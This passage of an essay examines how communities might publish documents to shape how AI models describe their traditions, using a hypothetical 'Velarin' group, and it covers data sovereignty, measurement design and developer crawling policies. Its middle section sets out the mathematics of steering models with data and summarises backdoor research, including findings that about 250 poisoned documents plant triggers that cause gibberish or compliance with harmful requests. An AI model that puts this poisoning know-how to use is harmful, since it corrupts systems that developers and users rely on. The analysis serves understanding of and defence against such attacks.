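Standard te reo leaves out a lot that speakers care about. Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato told Te Ao Māori News that the richness of te reo comes through in its dialects (*University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI*, 2026). His team built a synthetic voice from the speech of a woman named Katipa but held it back from public release. He is discussing with Katipa's three iwi how they could become the voice's guardians.

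The accuracy figures measure how well Te Hiku's own tool works. They provide no evidence about how withholding the archive has affected commercial chatbots' accounts of Māori tradition.

### A toolkit for "critical data injection"

A community can also adapt an open model and run it itself. In *Democratising Artificial Intelligence through Culture*, a report published by the German cultural relations institute ifa, Choi and Bucher describe a toolkit that teaches people without technical training to do this with an image generator. They call the method "critical data injection". Security researchers use the term for attacks, but Choi and Bucher apply it to data that counteracts a model's biases. They also argue for an "AI of the commons", meaning publicly funded systems that communities help to build and govern.

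The toolkit uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model alone and trains a small add-on. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted version is

*W′* = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With *B* only eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the add-on has 16,000, few enough to train on a good home computer.

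A user first generates images with the unmodified model to see what it gets wrong, then collects at least 25 pictures and writes a description of each. After training the add-on, the user generates images with and without it, using the same prompt and settings, so any difference between the images comes from the add-on.

Choi and Bucher tried this at a workshop in Seoul in December 2024. Eight participants each contributed 25 to 30 photographs of the city. For the prompt "Photo of Seoul", the original model tended to produce palaces, towers and empty modern streets. With the add-on, it produced neighbourhood corners, protest banners, rainbow flags and children playing.

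The workshop showed that a few hundred photographs can visibly change a local model. It did not test text, because Choi and Bucher considered describing photographs more intuitive than writing question-and-answer pairs for a language model. They acknowledge that the workshop had no effect on the commercial image generators that most people use. They published a few image pairs but did not count how often each subject appeared or have independent judges compare the pictures.

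A Velarin school could use the same technique on an open language model, and its pupils might get much better answers. But this wouldn't change the answers that the schoolteacher two countries away gets from ChatGPT.

Microsoft is testing a related approach that could eventually affect its own systems. Its Community Library Creator helps advocacy groups, including organisations of people with albinism and people with short stature, assemble about 400 annotated images each. Members then rate AI-generated pictures against their own idea of good representation. Each group owns its library, decides who may use it and can remove an image if the person in it changes their mind, according to Microsoft's *A new approach to AI data puts communities in charge*. The company gives no figures on whether its image generators have improved.

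### Reasons to hold back

The simplest objection to open release is that companies profit from the community's work. Nick Couldry, a critic of the technology industry's data practices, calls taking such data "a deeply colonial act" in Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*. By granting an open licence, a community makes the taking lawful but gives up its chance to ask for something in return.

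Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin researcher, told Axios that Indigenous communities deliberately keep some of their knowledge private. IBM Research Brazil and the University of São Paulo built a prototype writing assistant for Guarani Mbya, a Brazilian Indigenous language. Although they designed it with the community, it raised concerns about exposing the language and culture online. According to Tanner and Kerry, the project's leaders paused development until the community reached a consensus.

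Communities also find it hard to control their data after releasing it. New Zealand law cannot protect Te Hiku's language database, according to a 2024 Newsroom report cited in B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet*. Copyright generally covers a text's wording, not the facts in it, so a licence on the Velarin catechism would not stop anyone from explaining the salt-water ritual in other words.

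The usual argument against withholding data is that it leaves outsiders to describe the tradition. *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?* warns that restricting access to data from under-represented cultures could marginalise them further if everyone ends up using models that lack their languages. Tanner and Kerry add that keeping a language offline deprives its speakers of translation and editing tools.

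The strength of this reply depends on what outsiders have already published. Three hundred web pages describe the Velarin, and several explain the doorstep ritual wrongly. Withholding the council's explanation protects nothing, because the ritual takes place in the street and the wrong account is already online. If the Velarin also had a burial prayer that no outsider had heard, publishing it would expose something private without correcting any existing error. The council could wait and publish the prayer later, but it could not fully withdraw the prayer once it was published.

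### Conditions between open and closed

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 as a guide to handling data about Indigenous peoples. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The principles complement the older FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset can meet all four of those conditions even if the people it describes gain nothing and have no say.

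For the Velarin, collective benefit would mean asking what the valley gains from the release. Authority to control would mean that the congregations, not only the council's web editor, decide what goes online. Responsibility would require users of the data to show how they support the community, and ethics would require them to consider the Velarin's own view of possible harm. data.govt.nz's *Māori data and AI guidance for business* lists similar values, including authority and guardianship. Such principles can guide a willing partner, but they have no legal force of their own.

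Some communities write conditions into a licence. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License lets people share their data and cultural heritage without losing the right to benefit from them. Users in developing countries get broad permission, while users in richer countries are asked to give something back. The Esethu Framework, also from Africa, similarly opens data to researchers, lets African-owned organisations use it commercially and charges others a fee, according to Tanner and Kerry.

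Such terms can bring a large company to the table. Meesum Alam collected voice data for 39 at-risk languages in Pakistan, and the communities decided that research and other non-commercial use would be free while companies would have to negotiate. Meta did, according to *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?*

Speech in 39 rarely recorded languages is hard to find elsewhere, so the communities had something to bargain with. But the Velarin documents are mostly in English and would make up a tiny part of any corpus. A developer asked to pay for them would probably leave them out, and a collection limited to openly licensed text, such as the Common Pile, could not include them. Charging a fee would therefore defeat the purpose of seeding.

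The council could release the catechism and history openly and put conditions on the elders' recordings, which it has less reason to spread. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, has described such conditions for recordings shared with Te Hiku, under which nobody may profit from access to the recordings or reuse them beyond what the parties agreed.

### Who speaks for a tradition?

All of these arrangements assume that someone has the right to release or withhold the material. Estonian ministers disagreed publicly about that. The justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, argued that sharing the national corpus with developers was crucial for the language, and her ministry announced that Meta would be the second company to get access. The prime minister and the culture minister objected that the country's media archives "should not be given away lightly and for free", while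 the education minister sided with Pakosta. Pakosta's ministry then changed its announcement to say only that Meta was interested, Eesti Elu reported.

Everyone in that dispute wanted Estonian to survive, but they disagreed about who could give away text that journalists and cultural institutions had produced. A Velarin council would face the same question over sermons, since a preacher's family may feel the sermons belong to them.

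Religious communities also have to decide whose beliefs count as the standard. IslamTrust, a 2025 benchmark by Lahmar and colleagues, scores models against "consensus Sunni principles", and the best model reached 66.5%, according to *JaleesBench* (2026). A Shia Muslim could reasonably score some of the same answers differently. IslamTrust names its standard, so readers at least know whose view the scores reflect.

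The council could do the same by stating on each document who wrote it and who approved it. It could also host pages by Velarin who disagree with it, on equal terms. Otherwise, if a village still associates the salt water with spirits, documents from its own council might lead AI models to describe that belief as a mistake made by outsiders.

### How a community could measure its own effect

The council can learn more than Iceland's scores show if it plans the test before publishing anything. It should first ask several models a fixed list of questions and save every answer. Companies retire old models, so nobody can collect this baseline later. The council should keep the list private, because benchmarks often end up in training data, and a model could then learn the answers from the test itself.

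People who know the tradition should write and check the test questions. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from 12 Icelandic tests. It found no valid examples in the sample from one machine-translated test, and fewer than 10% in another. One question in a third test listed countries, and the correct answer, Turkey, appeared as *kalkúnn*, the Icelandic word for the bird. The sample from a test that people had translated and adapted had no severely flawed examples. A chatbot writing questions about the Velarin could make similar mistakes, or put the 1891 date in the answer key.

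The council should record each model's full version name, its settings and the test date, because the model behind the name "ChatGPT" changes. It should also test an open model that it can download and retest years later. Newer versions are not always better, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the later Claude 4 models on Miðeind's leaderboard. Scores are more useful than ranks. GPT-5 fell from second to sixth on an Irish-language leaderboard only because stronger models joined it, according to Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8*.

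**Adding a control topic.** Models may improve on every small tradition at once. The council should therefore ask matching questions about another tradition with a similar amount of text online and no new release. If *V* is the score on Velarin questions and *C* the score on the control topic, before (1) and after (2) the release, the estimated effect is

(*V*₂ − *V*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁).

Suppose the Velarin score rises from 20% to 45% while the control rises from 22% to 37%. The estimate is 25 − 15 = 10 percentage points.

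Many developers let programmers use their models without web search. The council should ask every question with and without search, because only the answers without search test what a model learned in training. If those answers improve in a model whose training data ended before the documents' release, the documents can't be the cause.

Even this design leaves doubt, because another event in the same period, such as a television documentary about the Velarin, could also affect models' answers. To address this, the council could list 200 minor facts that are not yet online, such as when each village congregation bought its bell, and publish a random half of them in the first release. A documentary would be about as likely to mention facts from either half, so a consistent difference between models' answers on the two halves would point to the council's pages as the cause.

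If a model gets about half of the questions right, then with 100 facts in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a gap would need to exceed roughly 14 points to be convincing. With 20 facts in each group, it would need to exceed about 31 points. Asking the same question repeatedly gives a steadier score for that question, but it doesn't make up for having too few questions.

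Framing has to be judged by people, so the council could ask three judges (a Velarin, a member of the neighbouring church, and a scholar of religion) to score the answers without knowing which model gave them or in what year. They could record whether each answer uses the word "sect", whether it attributes the word to anyone, and how soon the Velarin view appears. The judges should be able to agree on whether an answer gives the Velarin view before the church's, though they will sometimes disagree about whether it is fair.

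## How does open seeding differ from data poisoning?

A council that follows this plan will choose the answers it wants from models, prepare documents that get through the filters, and test whether the documents worked. An attacker would do much the same. Data poisoning aims to make a model behave in ways that its developer and users would reject, but it relies on the same crawl, filters and training as seeding, and the same mathematics describes both.

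### One formula for both

The mathematics comes from research on algorithmic collective action, in which people coordinate changes to their data to steer a model that someone else trains. Many of the examples involve sympathetic causes. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes ways for music streaming users to coordinate so that platforms treat emerging artists more fairly. Other researchers have studied how ride-hailing drivers could raise prices.

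In 2023 Hardt and colleagues described the data that a model learns from as a mixture:

*P* = α*P*₁ + (1 − α)*P*₀.

Here *P*₀ is the data that would exist without the group, *P*₁ is the group's own data, and α is the group's share of the total. If α is 0.01, one training example in a hundred comes from the group. The formula has no term for who the group is or what it wants.

The group's usual strategy is to plant a signal. Its members pair some feature of their examples, such as an agreed phrase, with the answer they want, and they succeed if the trained model gives that answer whenever the signal appears. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of how predictions affect the people they are about, gives the minimum success rate for a model that learns the mixture perfectly:

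success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · ξ,

where ξ is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal. If nobody else uses the signal, ξ is zero and even a tiny group should always succeed. If ξ is half of α, the minimum is about 50%. Once ξ reaches α, the formula guarantees almost nothing, although the group may still succeed. The survey cites research on backdoor attacks as evidence that suitable signals are easy to find, so the theory behind these sympathetic campaigns rests partly on the study of attacks.

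When a question mentions the Velarin, their name is the signal. If 270 of the council's documents and 20 of the outsiders' pages get through the filters, ξ is about 7% of α and the minimum success rate is 93%. If someone asks for a list of sects in the region, the signal is a word that appears in millions of other pages, and the formula doesn't guarantee any minimum success rate.

The figure of 93% is far too optimistic, because no real model learns perfectly. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, allow for this by multiplying ξ by

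(Δ + 2ε) / (1 − 2ε).

Δ measures how strongly the other data favour a different answer, and ε measures how far the model falls short of perfect learning, on a scale from 0 to 0.5. If all the outsiders' pages disagree with the council, Δ is 1. The multiplier is then 9 when ε is 0.4, and the minimum drops to 33%. There is no guarantee when ε is 0.45. Models recall rare facts so poorly that ε could easily be this large for a few hundred documents.

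The same mathematics gives a group's critical mass, the smallest share that ensures a chosen success rate. For a 90% rate and a perfect learner, the group needs about ten documents for every outside document that contains the signal. The council would need 200 documents if there were 20 outside pages, while a religion that appears in a million outside pages would need ten million. Both seeding and poisoning are therefore easiest on subjects that few others write about.

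### Mistakes and rivals

A group can also weaken its own signal. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 20,000 résumés to predict which careers suited each person. A simulated group added an agreed character to its résumés at regular intervals so that the model would link that character to one job. The researchers then made some members get the instructions wrong.

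A group that supplied 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group that supplied 0.5%, with 40% making mistakes. The smaller group had about 50 résumés, 45 of them correct, and the larger had about 100, 60 of them correct. The larger group did worse despite having more correct examples, which suggests that its faulty résumés did harm.

In that comparison, the members who made mistakes used both the wrong character and a random job. For the group with 0.5% of the data, such mistakes could cut the success rate from nearly 100% to below 60%. Using the wrong character with the right job did much less damage. For the council, this suggests that checking answers matters more than standardising wording. Pages that describe the washing in different ways should do little harm, but unchecked translations that say the salt water wards off spirits could undo the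 effect of correct ones. This is only weak evidence, because a résumé classifier is very different from a chatbot.

In the theory, honest disagreement also counts as noise. An elder who sincerely connects the salt water with spirits weakens the council's signal just as a typing error would. The council would leave her interview out if it cared only about steering models, but a community that wants to describe itself truthfully has a reason to include her and accept a weaker effect.

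Rival groups reduce the success rate further. In the 2025 framework, the penalty depends on how often rivals use the same signal and how much data they contribute. Suppose the neighbouring church gets 135 new documents through the filters, half as many as the council, and all of them call the Velarin a sect. For a perfect learner, the council's minimum success rate on questions about the label falls from 93% to 43%. A museum that published the council's account would add no penalty, because it shares the council's aim.

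*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) treats each group's signal as competing with rivals' signals and the unedited data. It shows how a group can calculate its minimum success rate with only partial knowledge of its rivals. The results held in tests on classifiers, models that choose from a fixed set of answers, trained on artificial and US census data. Nobody has proved the same guarantees for a language model writing about a religion.

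Some technical defences affect sympathetic groups and attackers alike. Differentially private training limits how much any one record can change a model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studied its effect on collective action, and Battiloro and colleagues cite evidence that it can make such action less successful. A developer who uses this training to protect privacy could also make the model less likely to learn from a small community.

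### What 250 documents can do

Until recently, researchers generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in a later experiment.

Far fewer were enough in that experiment, which Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. These documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when a particular trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size.

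The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one, but the attack had similar results on both. The researchers also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents again determined whether the attack worked.

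They found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The language backdoor gradually weakened over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned documents.

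### Why a tradition's image is harder to change

A few hundred documents can create a backdoor in a model but may have little effect on how it describes a tradition. This finding may therefore not be good news for the Velarin council, which hopes to get about 270 documents through the filters.

The main difference is that open seeding faces competing text, which data poisoning can avoid. A poisoning trigger can be so rare that it appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other document trains the model toward a different response and ξ is zero. But the name "Velarin" already appears on outsiders' pages, and millions of pages about other groups also compete because they contain the words used around it, such as "ritual" and "sect".

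The council's 270 documents would also cover hundreds of facts, whereas all 250 poisoned documents trained the model to do one simple thing. Perhaps only thirty of the council's documents would give the founding date, for example. For any one fact, the council may therefore have far fewer examples than the 100 that failed to create the backdoor.

A backdoor also has to work only in narrow circumstances. Souly and colleagues tested prompts containing something similar to the trigger, and the models usually behaved normally. An attacker wants this precision because it keeps the backdoor hidden. The council, however, wants its documents to affect answers to a wide range of questions. A teacher might ask when the Velarin began, whether they are a sect or why a neighbour is washing her doorstep.

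These differences may help explain why the result seems to conflict with the Hubble experiments. Wei and colleagues found that models memorised inserted texts less well when the corpus was five times larger. Souly and colleagues varied the corpus over a fourfold range without changing the size of the model, and saw no comparable loss.

Wei and colleagues removed documents that matched their insertions, but the insertions still shared a lot with the rest of the corpus. For example, one invented biography said that Dora Sloan was born in Phoenix, Arizona. A model completing "Dora was born in" has also learned from many sentences about other people's birthplaces, and a larger corpus adds more of them. A trigger that occurs nowhere else in the corpus doesn't have to compete with similar text. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

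In both studies, later training could erode what a model had learned. The council cannot infer from either study what to expect from a frontier model. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, about one-fortieth of the 10 trillion assumed for the Velarin.

### The official definition

Most definitions of data poisoning come from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it in a glossary of attacks on AI systems as an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". The glossary doesn't define "adversary". Everyone who publishes a web page controls a small part of the training data, so applying the definition requires first deciding who counts as an adversary.

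NIST's entry for "integrity violation" is more useful. It defines the term as forcing an AI system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that suits the attacker. If a developer wants its chatbot to answer accurately, documents that correct its answer from 1891 to 1874 make it perform better, even though the new answer also suits the council. But the chatbot performs worse if documents lead it to say, falsely, that every scholar regards the Velarin as a separate religion.

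The weakness of this definition is that the developer sets the objectives. If a company wanted its chatbot to praise a government, accurate reports of that government's corruption would make the chatbot worse at meeting the company's objective. The reporters would then count as attackers, although most people would blame the company.

Since the definition leaves so much open, it is worth trying the lines that people might draw between seeding and poisoning.

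### Intent and truth

Seeders and poisoners both intend to influence a model, so only a further aim, such as deceiving or harming someone, could distinguish them by intent.

Text can also influence a model without anyone intending it to. Brandon Stewart, a researcher on the study of Chinese state media, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that governments' efforts to shape public discussion can affect models, "sometimes unintentionally". Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers did not think governments had deliberately manipulated the models. They did warn that political actors could use media control in ways similar to data poisoning.

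Censorship can have the same effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, points out that Russian law effectively bans public statements about LGBT people that conflict with the state's position. Ordinary Russian pages on the subject will therefore be one-sided as a group, whatever their writers intended.

Using intent to distinguish open seeding from data poisoning would misclassify authors in both directions. A Velarin healer might publish fifty pages saying that the salt water cures infections, because she believes it and wants to help. A model that learned this could give dangerous advice. A spiteful neighbour might publish an accurate account of a council treasurer's fraud in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, and the model would learn something true. Developers also can't usually tell an author's intent from a web page.

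**Truth** is easier to check, at least for a founding date. But the data used to plant a backdoor that switches a model from English to German needn't contain any false statements. Four hundred accurate pages about the only three Velarin ever convicted of arson could also give a model a badly distorted picture of the community.

Two accounts can also be accurate and still conflict. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, Russian media emphasise who controls territory in practice, while Ukrainian media emphasise the internationally recognised borders. A fact-checker could approve articles from both sides without noticing that a model had learned from only one.

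A truth test would also reject a lot of harmless material, such as a Velarin legend in which a giant dug the valley with a spoon. A good test therefore has to accept legends, beliefs and disputed claims when the text attributes them to the people who hold them.

### Disclosure and hidden triggers

**Disclosure** means that authors say who they are and, ideally, say that they hope AI models will learn from their text. The council risks little by disclosing this, but an attacker has a strong reason to avoid it, because a developer who knew about the attack could remove the documents.

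But some honest authors need to stay anonymous. A Velarin woman with hostile neighbours might publish a truthful account of the washing without signing it, and a simple disclosure test would class her as an attacker. The test would also pass a signed lie, such as the BBC journalist's hot-dog ranking.

A better test is whether the authors pretend to be someone else. The woman withholds her name but doesn't invent another. If the council wrote two hundred glowing pages and presented them as the work of independent historians, readers and developers would give the pages more weight than they deserved.

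Where a text is published can raise suspicion but doesn't settle whether it is poisoning. Graf and colleagues studied attacks that use public discussion areas on other people's websites. An attacker could post the same claim there under hundreds of invented names. A Velarin volunteer could reach the training data by the same route, by commenting under his own name that a travel article has the founding date wrong.

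A disclosure on a page also may not reach the model or its users, because text extraction or a repost can drop an author's note. The council should therefore put the attribution in the same sentence as each important claim, as in "The Velarin council dates the first congregation to 1874, from its parish register."

**Hidden triggers** are the clearest sign of an attack. Under NIST's definition, a trojan (or backdoor) must have a trigger that is rare in normal use, so that the model otherwise works well and users suspect nothing.

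By that standard alone, "Velarin" could also be a trigger, because it is rare and the council's documents mostly affect answers to prompts that contain it. But people who type the name expect to hear about the Velarin, and anyone who had read the council's documents could roughly predict the answer. Nobody would expect an odd phrase in an ordinary question to produce gibberish. The test should therefore be whether the text has an effect that a reasonable reader wouldn't expect, however rare its words are.

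Even then, it would misclassify some useful work. NIST describes how privacy auditors plant "canaries", easily recognised artificial examples, in a training set and then check whether the model reproduces them. If it does, it could also leak real people's data. A canary is a rare string with a planned effect, but it benefits a developer who agrees to the audit. The council's plan to publish a random half of its minor facts, such as the dates of the village bells, works similarly, except that those facts are true and useful to readers.

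The test would also miss many attacks. A prankster could publish pages about an invented Velarin ritual in which families bury a boot, and the lie could affect the answer to anyone who asks about Velarin customs, without any trigger.

### Volume and harm

A group that publishes far more data than its size would suggest might be trying to drown out everyone else. The usual example is the Pravda network, with its millions of articles.

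The test works poorly for small communities and against small attacks. The council would have written most of what exists about the Velarin, so a limit on any one source's share of a subject would exclude the people who know the subject best. The backdoor in the 13-billion-parameter model took only 250 documents, too few for any volume limit to catch.

There is also no obvious baseline for what share is proportionate. State media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, but that may reflect how little other Uyghur text is online as much as how much the state publishes. A large share could be a sign of healthy public funding if a small language has a good public broadcaster, or of control if its press is censored. To tell which, someone would have to look at what the articles contain.

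The TildeOpen developers instead filtered partly by source, removing websites on lists of known disinformation outlets regardless of the language they published in. This avoids penalising a community for writing a lot, but it depends on the quality of the lists.

**Harm to third parties** matters because poisoning often harms people other than the developer. A false page about the neighbouring church could damage its members' reputations, and a model that gives bad medical advice could injure someone who has never heard of the Velarin.

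Truthful documents can also hurt people. Suppose the council publishes records showing that the church expelled Velarin families from their farms in 1902. The church's reputation might suffer, but leaving the records out would protect it only by keeping the history incomplete. An accurate interview about a family quarrel could do more serious harm by exposing private lives. That would be a good reason not to publish it, but it wouldn't make the interview poisoning, which is an attempt to corrupt a model.

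The test also wouldn't classify a lie as poisoning if it hurt nobody in particular. The boot-burying ritual may embarrass the Velarin slightly, and the hot-dog ranking harmed almost no one, but both would still make a model less accurate. Harm is more useful for judging how serious a case is than for deciding whether it is poisoning.

### Combining the tests

Most of the clear cases of poisoning involve deceiving someone. A hidden trigger deceives the developer about what the text does. A knowingly false claim deceives readers about the subject, and an invented author deceives them about the source. This suggests using three tests together:

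- **Expected effect:** could someone who had read the documents roughly predict how they would change the model's answers?
- **Honest claims:** do the authors believe what they state as fact, and do they attribute beliefs and disputed claims?
- **Honest source:** do the authors avoid pretending to be someone else, even if they leave out their names?

Text written to influence a model counts as open seeding if it passes all three tests. It counts as poisoning if it fails because of deliberate deception. The table applies the tests to some of the cases above, where "yes" means the text passes.

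| Case | Expected effect | Honest claims | Honest source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's signed catechism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seeding |
| A truthful anonymous account of the washing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seeding |
| A hidden trigger that produces gibberish | No | Doesn't apply | Usually no | Poisoning |
| An invented ritual, published as fact | Yes | No | Either | Poisoning, probably minor |
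| Accurate pages by fake "independent historians" | Yes | Yes | No | Poisoning, though the facts are true |
| A canary that the developer has agreed to | No | Doesn't apply | Yes | A test, since the developer knows |
| The healer's sincere claims about infections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Seeding, but dangerous |

The healer's pages pass because she believes what she writes, but no developer should want a model to repeat them as medical advice. The best response is to treat them as a factual error, which a developer can correct without accusing her of an attack. Similarly, if the council has misread its register and the first congregation met in 1878, its documents are wrong, but publishing them isn't poisoning.

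Intent has a more limited role in this combination. A text counts as seeding or poisoning only if its author wants to influence a model. This excludes most of the scripted Chinese news, which the government apparently wrote for human readers. Developers may still have good reason to filter that news, because it can affect models as much as a deliberate campaign. Intent to deceive also separates a lie from a mistake, but outsiders often have to infer it from behaviour, such as inventing authors or continuing to publish a claim after seeing clear evidence against it.

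A large volume of similar text is a reason to look more closely. A developer that finds 3 million similar articles should check who wrote them and whether their claims are accurate. A council that had written most of what exists about its own tradition would pass the same checks.

One-sided text that hides nothing remains hard to classify. The neighbouring church might publish hundreds of signed pages that call the Velarin a sect without mentioning that the Velarin disagree. The clergy would believe every word, and the effect on a model would be easy to predict. The council could do the same by publishing hundreds of pages that call the Velarin a separate religion without mentioning that the label is disputed. Both campaigns are closer to advocacy, which people have always published, than to planting a backdoor, and calling either one poisoning would make the term cover most religious writing.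 Unlike the signed pages, however, a model can repeat these claims without saying who made them.

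## What should developers permit?

Developers have to handle signed, one-sided pages in some way, whatever anyone calls them, and treating them all alike is a policy even if nobody has written it down. The same crawl collects the council's catechism, the neighbouring church's pages about the Velarin, a government's news and a shop's advertisements.

### What developers take in now

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the European Union on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including Common Crawl and pages that its crawler GPTBot collected up to about May 2026. A page that GPTBot saved in May could therefore have been in the training data of a model released four months later, much sooner than a community should usually expect. OpenAI filtered the text for quality and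 safety, removed duplicates, and used a US government list of piracy sites to help decide what to exclude. The summary does not mention any check on why someone wrote a page.

Website owners have several ways to refuse. Anthropic runs one bot that collects training text, another that indexes pages for search and a third that fetches pages when a user asks a question. A site can block each of them in robots.txt. On 30 October 2026 the company also began to honour a general "no AI training" signal, based on draft work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. A rule that names Anthropic's training bot overrides the general signal, so if the Velarin council's web host adds the signal to every site by default, the council can still allow that bot by adding its own rule. Neither company describes a way for a site to ask for inclusion.

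Partnerships are the other way to supply data to developers, but OpenAI says it doesn't pursue them "solely for access to publicly available data". A small community may therefore have to choose between open release and a partnership. Once the council has published all its data, it has little left to offer a developer except help with testing.

People also choose sources during post-training. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling firm Surge AI, listing which websites gig workers should use and avoid while helping to improve Claude's answers. The list became public because its Google Drive folder was open to anyone.

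### What the EU template reveals

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name their crawlers, the largest public datasets they used, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content scraped. Small companies need only name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their training data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

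A complete list could be useful even to the Velarin. Many websites have only a handful of pages, so a site with 2,000 documents could plausibly make the top 10%. If it did, the council would know that the developer had used some of its text, though not which documents.

But the domain list covers only pages that the developer's own crawlers collected. If the Velarin pages came through Common Crawl, the developer would only have to name Common Crawl. The European Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain. For commercially licensed data, the template requires little more than a yes or no and the type of media. If a government deliberately supplied an archive under a private licence, the public summary wouldn't have to name the government.

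The template calls for a list of domains, but OpenAI named kinds of site, such as legal and government resources and "region-specific portals". The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had already criticised an earlier OpenAI summary on this point. In *GPT-5.5* (2026), the lab rates the missing domain list as a high-severity problem.

Disclosure has still grown quickly. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By December, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that appeared to need one but for which the lab could not find any. GPT-6 Astra's summary received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most of Anthropic's received a C and a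 D+. The top grades went to small open developers, including Pleias, which received an A+ for both. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, mentions the Silesian and Kashubian editions of Wikipedia (Blankvoort et al., 2026), so speakers of those languages can learn that the model was trained on their text.

The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Pressure from regulators may produce fuller lists of training data, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that these would be enough, because they don't explain why a developer included something or how anyone could contest the choice. Outsiders don't know how the large developers' crawlers choose pages, though Orr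 cites research suggesting that crawlers can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. The council's new website would meet only the language condition.

### Consulting faith leaders

Some developers also talk to religious groups directly. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes a first round of talks with clergy, scholars and other thinkers from over 15 religious or cross-cultural groups. The Associated Press story *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) reports that Meta, Google and Amazon have sent representatives to meet with the Vatican. Larger churches can also ask for meetings themselves. US Catholic bishops have formed an AI task force and met technology leaders, according to *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Gina Christian, 2026).

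Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher of religion at Notre Dame, attended one of Anthropic's meetings and was impressed by how seriously the company engaged. Staff explained how their models work, then the visitors responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Good advice on these questions could help a company decide how an AI system should behave, but it might not correct a model that dates the first Velarin congregation to 1891.

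Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, has a deeper objection. He told Fauria that companies looking for moral principles in religion tend to treat it as "a rule book", an idea that comes from scriptural and mainly Abrahamic religions. Extracting principles then favours those religions and distorts traditions that don't see themselves primarily as systems of ethics. A company might extract "Forgive your neighbours" from the doorstep washing, but this leaves out the salt, the season and the neighbours who watch, which a Velarin might say are the ritual.

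Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of religious studies, says that people who practised what we now call Buddhism and Hinduism did not see them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. A developer that keeps a list of religions to consult is therefore already taking a position on questions like whether the Velarin are a sect.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. If the weights followed population, 40,000 Velarin would count for about one part in 200,000. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar on Meta's Oversight Board, worries that AI mixes traditions together until none of them makes sense. Anthropic has said that it doesn't want to align its models with any one tradition and is looking for "careful, accumulated thinking" about how good character forms. This addresses concerns about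 favouring one tradition better than it addresses Carozza's worry, because he objects to accumulating ideas from different traditions.

Keane's objection applies much less to published archives. Interviews and parish histories keep the particulars that a list of principles would leave out, and a company can use them without deciding what the tradition is really about. If developers want models to describe traditions well, they need this kind of text as well as advice.

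### Four cases to test a policy

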